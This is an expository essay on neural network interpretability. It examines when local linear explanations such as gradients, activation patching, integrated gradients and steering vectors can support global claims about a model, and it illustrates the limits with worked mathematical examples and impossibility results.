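# When local linear explanations of a neural network add up to a global understanding

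## Local linear explanations and global claims

A neural network is a function with very many parameters, whose values are learned from examples. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Many interpretability methods treat the network as linear around one example. They assign a number to each part of the input, or to each internal part of the network, and treat the effects of the parts as adding up. This is usually a fair approximation close enough to the example.

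People who ask for explanations mostly want to know how a model behaves across many inputs. A safety team wants to know which part of a model makes it refuse dangerous requests, whoever is asking and however they phrase it. An auditor of a credit model wants to know how it treats all applicants. Whether local explanations can answer such questions depends on how they are combined and on how much the network's slope changes between the inputs where it was measured.

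### How a network computes an answer

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write a deep network as a chain of functions, f(x) = f_L(… f_2(f_1(x))). Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. For example, a layer with one input and one output might double the input, subtract 6, and replace a negative result with zero. An input of 5 then gives 4, while inputs of 1 and 2 both give 0. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations.

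Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Analyzing transformers in terms of this stream goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every layer reads from the stream and adds its results to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, process each position separately, and their individual units are called neurons. A component is a head, a neuron or anything else that one can change separately. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds to the stream twice, so the final vector at a position is the starting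 vector plus 64 additions.

An unembedding matrix then turns the last vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A logit of 12 for "Paris" and 9 for "Rome" makes "Paris" about 20 times as probable, because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that, because the last vector is built by addition, each logit is a sum of direct contributions, one from each head, each feed-forward block and the original token, leaving aside a final rescaling.

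The model is nonlinear despite that sum, because what a head in layer 20 contributes depends nonlinearly on what the first 19 layers put into the stream. A head computes a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions and gets the weights by comparing those vectors, so a change in the stream alters both the vectors and their weights. Normalization steps divide each vector by a measure of its own size. Neurons apply a nonlinear function, as in the one-number example.

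A gradient lists how fast one output of a function changes as each input changes. For the function x²y at x = 3 and y = 2, the gradient is (12, 9), so raising x by 0.01 raises the result by about 0.12. A Jacobian holds the gradients of several outputs, one per row. For the outputs x + y and xy at the same point, the rows are (1, 1) and (2, 3). If a network's stream has 4,096 numbers at each position, the Jacobian between two layers at a single position has nearly 17 million entries.

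### Local linear accounts

A local linear account describes a network as a linear function, valid at or near one input or one internal state. The simplest form is the first-order expansion f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀), which splits into one term per input variable. Samek and colleagues apply it to a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one mix with low predicted strength, the low cement content and young age of the concrete lower the prediction, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offsets them.

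Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define local and global explanations without relying on gradients. They define a local explanation as a simple model with low error inside a ball of radius r around one input, so a local explanation is incomplete without a radius. A global explanation is a simple model with low error over the whole region relevant to the task.

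Local surrogates fit this definition most directly. LIME, a widely used example, samples variations on one input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple, typically linear model to those outputs. The model's coefficients summarize the network's behavior across the samples, so they can differ from the network's slope at the input itself.

Steering vectors are added to a network's activations. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes the common method, which is to average the activations over prompts that show a behavior, subtract the average over prompts that show its opposite, and add the difference v to the stream with a chosen strength α, x ← x + αv. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the approach to 2023 work that used single pairs of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and a 2024 refinement that averaged over many pairs. The method relies on the linear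 representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Using the same v on every prompt treats a local account as a global one.

An attribution graph maps linear effects for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's feed-forward blocks with features, units of meaning that a separately trained network extracts from the activations. It then freezes the attention weights and normalization factors at the values they had on the prompt. With correction terms for whatever the features miss, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. The input to each feature is the sum of the weights on the arrows that lead into it.

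A linear explanation can match a network's output exactly at one input and still mispredict the effect of a small change to that input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses a similar freezing step, the "detached Jacobian", to rewrite a model's prediction for a given input as a linear system. Freezing can introduce this error even in a simple function. If we write x² as x times x and freeze the first factor at 3, we get 3x, which gives the correct value of 9 at x = 3 but has a slope of 3, while the slope of x² there is 6.

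The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages the Jacobian from a given layer to the last one over token positions and a thousand prompts. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to produce a word with how the concept is used in that context, and averaging is meant to isolate the general tendency. The lens replaces all the later layers with the averaged matrix and returns a ranked list of words for any activation.

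### Activation patching as the exact intervention

All of these are approximations, and checking one requires an exact measurement. For internal components, the usual check is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as three runs of the model. The first run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and stores the activations. The second processes "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves toward "Paris", the stored activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

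The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt, but might not affect the components that recall the city. The direction of patching also matters, because copying an activation from a run that shows the behavior into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a component C fires only when A and B both do. Restoring A alone then has no effect, while breaking A alone ruins the output. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone recovers the output and breaking A alone has no effect.

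The intervention is exact in that its measurement uses no linear approximation, but the result applies only to one pair of prompts, one component and one way of scoring the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different scores and different ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations.

Patching is also slow, because every component needs its own run. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) replaced the intervention with a gradient. The estimated effect is the difference between the two activations multiplied by the slope of the score at the unpatched activation. If a neuron's activation would move from 1.0 to 1.5 and the slope is 4, the estimate is a change of 2. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate the effects of all components. Nanda estimated a speedup of about 30,000 times for patching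 every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. The estimates can differ from the results of real patches, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two classes of cases in which they are wrong.

### The scope of a global claim

A global claim about a model is supposed to hold over a named range of inputs, sizes of change and sets of components. Suppose that patching one attention head raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 on a prompt about the Colosseum. "This head's job is to retrieve locations" is a global claim because it goes beyond this result to cover landmarks nobody tried, larger and smaller changes to the head, and cases where other heads have changed too.

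An attention head in GPT-2 Small shows how much a local explanation can differ from a global one. Researchers who studied narrow tasks had found "negative heads", which systematically lowered the correct answer's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on text resembling the model's whole training distribution. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favor "love" again, so suppressing it makes "war" more likely. The head had seemed to oppose correct answers because the narrow tasks happened to contain cases where the repeated word was right.

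To measure how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. They compared the resulting damage with the damage from removing the head's direct effect entirely, and found that copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the effect. Among the completions where the head mattered most, it preserved 88.1%. This is a global claim, limited to ordinary text and to removals made in one head at a time. It is still incomplete, because the paper does not explain precisely when, or how strongly, suppression switches on in different contexts.

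*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes a narrower claim about similar heads in three other models. In each model, it selects the head that most harms performance on prompts built from sentence templates when its output is replaced by its average. The selected heads attend to the repeated name and lower its logit, though the average attention ranges from 0.336 to 0.934. These results support a suppression role on the templates, but showing that suppression is the heads' main role would require the kind of test that McDougall and colleagues ran on ordinary text.

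Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state the quantity they are estimating and the class of interventions it refers to. In their example, changing some activations makes a model refuse. This supports the claim that intervening on those activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not show that they are the refusal mechanism or that the result carries over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). The request is reasonable and easy to meet, at least for the range of prompts, since every experimenter knows which prompts they tested.

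Some claims also hold across models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked heads that attend to the previous token through the training of four sizes of the Pythia models, each with several random starting points. The heads emerged at around a thousand training steps in all four sizes, but their position in the network was much less consistent. The claim that models of this family develop such a head may therefore generalize from one model to another, even if the claim that it sits in layer 3 does not.

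### Four ways of combining local accounts

Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, describe moving from local to global understanding by explaining single cases, then groups of cases, then modules, then the whole model. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) adds the condition that the composition of the parts also needs explaining. Four operations can combine the parts, and a simple café example can illustrate each one. The café sells 100 cups of coffee a day at $3 each and takes in $300.

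Extension uses a slope measured at one point to predict the effect of a finite change. If a café sells 100 cups of coffee and one more would bring in $3, extension predicts that 50 more would bring in $150. But if the milk runs out at 130 cups, the café can sell only 30 more, which bring in $90. Revenue from cake sold at a separate till still adds to the total, so summing separate effects works even though the slope overestimates the extra coffee revenue. Attribution patching and increasing the strength of a steering vector both depend on extension.

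Summation adds the effects of separate components to predict their joint effect. If 100 cups sell at $3 each, raising the price by $1 brings in another $100 as long as no customer leaves, and selling 20 more cups at the original price brings in another $60. Doing both brings in $480, a gain of $180 rather than the $160 predicted by adding the two effects. The extra $20 is an interaction, which occurs even though revenue is exactly linear in price and in cups sold when only one of them changes. Nanda notes that attribution scores in a network add up across the heads of one layer but not across heads in different layers, because later activations depend on earlier ones.

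Averaging combines local explanations from many inputs into a single explanation for all of them. Suppose rain brings 40 extra customers to the branch by the station, while the kiosk in the park loses 40. At $3 a cup, the branch gains $120 and the kiosk loses $120, so the average effect is zero, which is wrong for both places. Both local figures are correct, and within each place they may extend to other inputs and add up without error.

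Chaining combines the linear explanations of successive stages into one explanation of the whole path by multiplying their slopes. If each degree of cold brings in 5 more customers and each customer spends $4, a degree should add $20 in sales. The multiplication is valid only if the second slope is measured under the conditions that the first stage produces. If the manager measured the $4 on mild days, but people escaping the cold buy a $2 tea, a degree adds $10, even though both measurements were accurate where the manager took them. Small errors also multiply, so ten stages that are each overestimated by 10% give an answer 2.6 times too large. Ameisen and colleagues report that errors can compound across layers in the same way when their features replace the feed-forward blocks.

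Since each operation can fail while the other three hold, evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

| Kind of evidence | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds and impossibility proofs | How large the error of extension, summation or chaining can become, and which global questions local accounts cannot settle |
| Audits of local surrogates | Whether single accounts are faithful, and whether averages of them are |
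| Comparisons with exact interventions | Extension when one component changes; summation when several change together |
| Geometric measurements of activations | How far a direction extends, and whether one direction serves many inputs |
| Tests of averaged maps | Averaging |
| Case studies of circuit graphs | Chaining, on the prompts studied |
| Networks small enough to check completely | All four, over every possible input |

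## What calculus guarantees when linear pieces are combined

Calculus gives an exact rule for each of the four operations, and an expression for the error when the rule's conditions fail. Functions of one or two variables are enough to show both. The same rules explain why a linear description can reproduce a network's output to many decimal places on every input without describing the network as a whole.

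### How far a slope extends

The Taylor expansion writes a smooth function near a point x₀ as a series of terms in the step δ:

f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + f′(x₀)δ + ½f″(x₀)δ² + ⅙f‴(x₀)δ³ + …

Extending a linear approximation keeps the first two terms of the Taylor series and drops the rest. Halving the step cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the cubic term to an eighth, so the slope term dominates for small steps. With many variables, the Jacobian replaces f′ and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, replaces f″. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usable radius shrinks where curvature is large.

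Take tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1 and has a slope of exactly 1 at zero.

| Step from 0 | Slope alone | Slope and cubic term | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.0997 | 0.0997 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 2.000 | −0.667 | 0.964 |

For tanh expanded around zero, the slope predicts about twice the true value at a step of 2. Adding the cubic term makes the prediction worse, and adding the next term brings it to 3.6. Further terms do not help, because the series diverges for steps longer than about 1.57.

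Extending the slope in the other direction, from 2 back to 0, underestimates the change. The curve is nearly flat at 2, with a slope of 0.07, so the predicted drop in output is 0.14. The actual drop is 0.96. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an extreme case using the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their one-neuron network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a gradient method gives x no credit for the rise in output, though x alone produced it.

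For a finite step of size δ, the error of extension is at most ½Mδ² if the second derivative never exceeds M in size anywhere along the step. For tanh between 0 and 2, M is about 0.77, which allows an error of up to 1.54 (the actual error is 1.04). But M depends on the whole step, so it can't be found from the gradient at the starting point. Measuring the curvature there would not have helped in this example either, because the second derivative of tanh at zero is zero. The two prompts in a patching experiment fix the size of the step, so calculus alone cannot establish whether attribution patching is accurate, and later comparisons with exact patches have to settle it.

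### Interactions between components

With two components a and b, the quadratic part of the expansion has three terms: ½H_aa δa² + ½H_bb δb² + H_ab δa δb. The diagonal Hessian entries H_aa and H_bb measure how the response to each component curves on its own. The off-diagonal entry H_ab measures how much the slope in a changes when b changes, and it is the leading source of error when the effects of a and b are summed.

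The function M(a, b) = a + b + ab isolates this error, because the diagonal entries of its Hessian are zero and H_ab is 1. Starting from (0, 0), raising a to 1 increases M by 1, and so does raising b to 1. The slopes at (0, 0) predict both effects exactly. Raising both gives M(1, 1) = 3, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate effects. That difference is H_ab times the product of the two changes. Exact activation patches on one component at a time would also give effects of 1 and 1, so replacing gradients with such patches does not remove this error.

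The interaction's share of the joint effect grows with the size of the changes. When a and b each rise by 0.1, the separate effects sum to 0.2 and the joint effect is 0.21, so the interaction is about 5% of the joint effect. When each rises by 10, the separate effects sum to 20 and the joint effect is 120, so the interaction is about 83%.

For changes of any size, the interaction equals the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b integrated over the rectangle between the starting values and the final ones. Separate effects therefore add up for every pair of changes only if that derivative is zero throughout, which means that the function has the form g(a) + h(b). Variables can still interact when the derivative is zero only at the starting point. For example, the product abc has a zero gradient and a zero Hessian at the origin, and raising any one or two of its variables to 1 leaves it at zero,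 but raising all three gives 1. Checking pairs from the origin would miss this interaction, and a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

### Exact totals from path integrals

Since the trouble with extension is that slopes change along the way, one remedy is to add up the slopes over the whole journey. Sundararajan and colleagues built their attribution method, integrated gradients, on this idea. The method starts from a baseline x′ that represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the input x. The credit for variable i is

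IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the line approximate the integral. The credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The rate at which F changes along the line is the sum over all variables of (x_i − x′_i) times the slope in x_i, and integrating that rate gives the total change in F.

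For M, the slope in a is 1 + b. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), b rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the slope averages 1.5 and a's attribution is 1.5. By symmetry, b's attribution is also 1.5, and the two add up to the correct total of 3. For tanh between 0 and 2, the same calculation gives the exact change, which is about 0.96.

Yet neither variable ever has an effect of 1.5. Raising a adds 1 if b is 0 and 2 if b is 1. Integrated gradients has divided the interaction equally between the two variables, but other divisions are just as exact. Moving along the a axis first and then along the b axis assigns 1 to a and 2 to b, while the opposite order reverses these numbers. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that completeness holds for any path. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit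 to variables with interchangeable roles and equal values. That is a good reason to choose it as a convention, but 1.5 still does not predict what happens when someone removes a.

The gap is wider in an example that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss, the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is always the smaller number on the straight line from baseline to input. Yet raising x₁ alone from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output, because x₂ is still 0. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the variables one at a time, gives each variable half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

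Completeness also requires the gradient to exist along the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that this can fail for networks with ReLU or max functions. For example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the crease of max(x₁, x₂), where the gradient does not exist. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that the function be differentiable almost everywhere, and max meets that condition because the crease has no area in the plane. A path is unlikely to run along a crease with real data, though such cases are easy to construct.

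### Chaining slopes through layers

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a composite function is the product of the Jacobians of its stages. This product is exact at a given input as long as each stage's Jacobian is evaluated at the value the earlier stages produce for that input.

Squaring a number twice gives x⁴. At x = 1, each squaring has a slope of 2, so the slope of the whole chain is 2 × 2 = 4 and its linear approximation is 4x − 3. The approximation gives 1.4 at x = 1.1, close to the true value of about 1.46, but at x = 2 it gives 5 when the true value is 16.

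Most of that error of 11 comes from the second stage. The first stage's line, 2x − 1, gives 3 where the correct square is 4. The second stage's line, 2u − 1, then turns 3 into 5. If it had received the correct 4, it would have returned 7, still 9 short of 16. The remaining 2 is the first stage's error of 1, doubled by the slope of the second stage's line. In a deep network, each layer adds its own error and multiplies the errors from earlier layers.

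DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older attribution methods, replace slopes with finite differences and pass these "discrete gradients" back through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule does not hold for discrete gradients in general. They are right when a layer passes on two or more numbers, but their formula has only one intermediate number, and in that case the ratios cancel. For example, if x goes from 1 to 2 and is squared twice, the ratios are 3 and 5, and their product, 15, is the true change. Suppose instead that x feeds both inputs of M, so that a = b = x. As x goes from 0 to 1, changing a alone raises M by 1, and so does changing b alone. The chained total is therefore 2, but M actually rises by 3. Derivatives avoid this problem because an interaction is proportional to the product of two changes, which vanishes faster than either change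 as the step shrinks.

The residual stream in a transformer multiplies the number of routes a signal can take. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, write the Jacobian of a stack of L blocks as a product of factors I + Dγ_l. The identity matrix I represents the stream passing a block unchanged, and Dγ_l is the Jacobian of what the block adds. Multiplying this out gives 2^L terms, one for every set of blocks that a signal might pass through. A 32-layer model that adds to the stream twice per layer has 2^64 such paths, or about 18 quintillion. The terms sum exactly to the stack's Jacobian at the given input, but each path's coefficient depends on the state that the earlier blocks produced on that prompt, so it may differ on another prompt.

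### Networks made of flat pieces

If a network's only nonlinearity is the ReLU, a local linear explanation can be extended over a finite area with no error, because the network is piecewise linear. Each neuron is either on, passing its value through, or off, returning zero. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network computes a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set of inputs that share one on-off pattern an activation region and prove that every such region is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it.

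Each linear region of a ReLU network is convex, so if an input and a changed version of it activate the same neurons, every point between them does too, and the gradient at the first predicts the output at the second exactly. Running the network on both inputs is enough to check whether this condition holds. The effects of separate changes may not add up when the changes are combined. For example, the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1.5) outputs 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so changing either input alone has no effect, but it outputs 0.5 at (1, 1). Second derivatives cannot detect such interactions, because they are zero wherever they exist and the interactions in a ReLU network arise only from crossing boundaries between regions.

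How useful this is depends on how many regions there are. A network with one hidden layer of m neurons and n inputs generally has C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. Three neurons and two inputs give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. In an example from *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026), adding a fourth neuron in a second layer splits six of the seven regions in two, giving 13 in total. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the formula gives 2^m. A network with one hidden layer of 60 neurons and a 784-pixel image as input thus has about 10¹⁸ regions, most of them presumably in parts of the input space that contain no realistic images.

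The maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, but Hanin and Rolnick prove a bound on the average number for randomly initialized networks that does not depend on depth. The average per unit of volume is at most (T × neurons)ⁿ/n!, where n is the input dimension and T is a constant that depends on the size of the network's gradients and the spread of its biases. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count began near half the square of the number of neurons, or 1,800 for three layers of 20, and changed little during training.

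The gap between the maximum and the estimated number of linear pieces is just as large along a single straight line. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) uses a proven limit on the number of pieces a ReLU network can have on a line, which is the product of (width + 1) over all layers. For three layers of 64 neurons, the limit is 274,625. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for a network with one input is about the number of neurons, or 192 in this case. Even by that estimate, a slope that holds on one piece covers only one of about 192 pieces of the line.

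A complete map of the regions would combine local explanations into a true global one. Gaines and Bi prove that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbors as the network has inputs, regardless of the network's size. Describing the surroundings of one input is therefore often manageable, although regions that contain data tend to have more neighbors than the rest. Mapping all the regions is infeasible for most networks. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that even counting them is #P-hard with one hidden layer, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. With two or more hidden layers, the count is also hard to approximate well.

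### An exact matrix for every input

Current language models are not piecewise linear, because their attention weights, normalization factors and usual activation functions vary smoothly with the input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025 workshop paper) nevertheless obtains an exact matrix form by freezing chosen terms, the same technique used in the detached Jacobian.

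The method relies on each operation in these models having the form A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. In normalization, Golden freezes the divisor at its value on the prompt. The activation function Swish multiplies x by a gate between 0 and 1, and Golden freezes the gate. Golden also freezes the attention weights but lets the vectors they multiply vary. The remaining computation is linear, and its Jacobian consists of one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector.

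The reproduction is as exact as the computer's arithmetic permits. The earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reported a relative error of about one part in a thousand with 16-bit numbers and one part in a million with 32-bit numbers. Golden reports an error below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers. The error falls with each gain in numerical precision, as expected if rounding were its only source. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same input gives a result far from the output.

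We can infer little about other inputs from this accuracy, because matching a single output is easy. Suppose a function returns 10 for the input (1, 2). The weights (2, 4) reproduce it, since 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, and so do (10, 0) and (0, 5). For any input other than zero and any output, infinitely many matrices turn one into the other, whatever the function does elsewhere. The detached Jacobian is more informative than an arbitrary matrix from this set because it follows the model's own operations, but it also depends on which terms are frozen. Each feed-forward block in Llama 3 models multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx, and Golden freezes Swish(Wx). Freezing Zx and the gate inside Swish instead would give the same output with a different matrix.

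The frozen version also responds wrongly to changes in its input, just as freezing one factor of x² gave the wrong slope. Golden acknowledges this limit and calls the models "pointwise" linear, because the matrices differ for every input sequence and become very different a short distance away. Each matrix applies to only one input, whereas a matrix in a ReLU network applies to every input in its region. Golden answers that prompts are made of whole tokens, so a model never receives the points in between. That is fair for text inputs, but it does not cover patching or steering, which move internal activations to values in between. It also leaves open how the matrices for two different prompts are related. A global account would need a rule for how A(x) changes with x, and that rule would contain all the nonlinearity that the method froze.

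Golden takes a matrix from an intermediate layer on the phrase "The Golden Gate", applies it to a new prompt, and blends the result into the new prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continues "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden presents these as pilot results, with one example for each of three models. They suggest that the matrix carries the concept from one prompt to another. The test does not address whether the matrix predicts what the model would do on the new prompt without the intervention.

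### Keeping the remainder

Chen and colleagues use jets, which are Taylor polynomials of some order k, to split a model into separate paths from input to output. Their jet expansions also keep the part of the computation that these paths do not capture.

When the residual stream contains the sum of two earlier contributions, x₁ and x₂, the next block computes γ(x₁ + x₂), and a nonlinear γ does not split into one part for each. Chen and colleagues expand γ around x₁ and x₂ separately, then take a weighted average of the two expansions. They calculate the remainder by subtracting this average from the block's actual output, so the paths and remainder always add up to the original output.

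For a purely linear residual network, the expansion gives all 2^L paths and the remainder is zero. Networks with only ReLU nonlinearities also have exact first-order expansions, but only because the weights may change with the input. For example, consider ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1, where the correct value is 2. The expansion around 3 gives 2 and the expansion around −1 gives 0, so the first must get all the weight. If x₂ is −4 instead, the correct value is 0. The expansion around 3 now gives −1 and the expansion around −4 gives 0, so the second must get all the weight. The detached Jacobian is also exact on every input because it changes with the input.

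Raising the order may not shrink the remainder, because the expansion points are individual contributions, which can lie far from the sum that the block receives, just as 2 lies too far from 0 for the tanh series to converge. Chen and colleagues say they do not guarantee that the expansion approximates the model. In tests on GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo 2.7B, averaged over 100 sentences, the cosine similarity between the expansion's logits and the model's was often between 0.85 and 1. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores size. If an expansion doubled every logit, the similarity would still be 1, but a token that the model considers 20 times as probable as another would become about 400 times as probable.

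Some uses of the method accept a large remainder. Chen and colleagues pick out the short paths that predict a word from the previous word alone and evaluate them on the whole vocabulary, without prompts. The result covers all inputs but only a small part of the computation. They used it to compare Llama-2-7B with its chat version. After chat training, the score on the toxicity benchmark ToxiGen fell from 21.25 to 0, but the weight of toxic word pairs in the extracted paths hardly changed, from 0.0345 to 0.0338. They took this to mean that training had hidden the toxic associations without removing them. A separate test supports that interpretation. It ran the full model, including the remainder, on prompts designed to provoke toxic text, and on the hardest prompts the rate of toxic output fell only from 88% to 84%.

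### What an average slope measures

A natural comparison for an averaged Jacobian, such as the one in the Jacobian lens, is the least-squares slope, the slope of the straight line with the smallest mean squared error over the same inputs. For one variable h, it is Cov(f(h), h)/Var(h). This formula uses the function's values but not its derivatives, so there is no obvious reason for the least-squares slope to equal the averaged Jacobian.

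For Gaussian inputs they agree exactly, by an identity named after the statistician Charles Stein. Let p be the probability density of h. The average slope is ∫ f′(h)p(h) dh. Integration by parts turns this into −∫ f(h)p′(h) dh, provided that f(h)p(h) goes to zero at both ends. A Gaussian density with mean μ and variance σ² satisfies p′(h) = −p(h)(h − μ)/σ². Substituting gives

E[f′(h)] = E[f(h)(h − μ)]/σ² = Cov(f(h), h)/Var(h)

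which is the least-squares slope. Yan and colleagues carry out the same derivation for vectors, where the average Jacobian equals Cov(f(h), h)Cov(h)⁻¹, and use it to explain why the Jacobian lens works.

For f(h) = h³ with a standard normal h, the average slope is E[3h²] = 3 and the least-squares slope is E[h⁴]/E[h²] = 3/1 = 3. If h is instead uniform between −1 and 1, the average slope is 3 × ⅓ = 1 but the least-squares slope is (1/5)/(1/3) = 0.6.

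Yan and colleagues give the least-squares slope minus the average slope as E[f̃(h)r(h)]. Here f̃ is f with its mean subtracted, and r(h) is the distribution's score, the derivative of log p(h), minus the score of a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, −(h − μ)/σ². The formula also requires f(h)p(h) to be zero at the ends of the range, which is not true for f(h) = h³ and a uniform distribution on [−1, 1]. The uniform density is flat, so its score is 0 and r(h) = 3h. The formula then gives E[3h⁴] = 0.6, but the true difference is −0.4 because the formula omits the boundary term from the integration by parts. That term is 1, since f(h)p(h) is ½ at the upper end and −½ at the lower, and subtracting it gives 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

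In the uniform case, a line with the average slope predicts with a mean squared error of 0.076, more than three times the best line's 0.023. The extra 0.053 is the squared difference in slope, 0.16, times the variance of h, ⅓. Yan and colleagues add the squared slope difference to the best line's error without weighting it by the variance, which is correct only if the activations are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 in every direction.

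Even when the two slopes agree, the line may fit poorly. If h is standard normal, the best line for h³ explains 60% of its variance. For h², both slopes are zero, so the line predicts the same output for every h, even though h completely determines h².

The identity also assumes that the output depends on h alone. In a transformer, later layers also read other token positions. Suppose an activation h copies a value from the context, but later layers read that value from another position instead. Changing h then has no effect on the output, so the Jacobian is zero on every prompt and so is its average. Across prompts, h still predicts the output perfectly, with a least-squares slope of 1 if the output equals that value.

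## Proofs of what local explanations cannot establish

The failures so far came from single functions chosen because they break a method, while impossibility proofs cover whole families of models. Most of these proofs construct two models that have the same local explanation but require different answers to the user's question. How much a proof implies about a real network depends on its assumptions about which models are possible.

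### One attribution, opposite behaviors

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that give each input feature a number, based on a model f, an input x and a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of them. As before, a method is complete if these numbers add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-variable functions, each feature gets the number it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients is both complete and linear, and so is SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

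The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around x and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighborhood the user asks about. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behavior of interest with linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition because they can represent piecewise linear functions.

Suppose a model has one feature, the input is 3, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know how the output behaves between 2 and 4. Completeness alone then fixes the attribution at f(3) − f(0).

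| Model | Output from 0 to 2 | Output from 2 to 4 | Attribution at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 3 |
| B | 2x | 6 − x | 3 |
| C | 3 − x/2 | x | 0 |

A and B have the same attribution, but raising the feature from 3 to 3.5 raises A's output by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5. A and C are identical between 2 and 4, yet their attributions are 3 and 0. C's attribution of zero therefore does not mean that the feature has no effect. The general proof preserves whatever behavior near x the user cares about, then changes the slope of a straight piece outside that neighborhood to give the attribution any chosen value. By linearity, the construction extends to models with many features.

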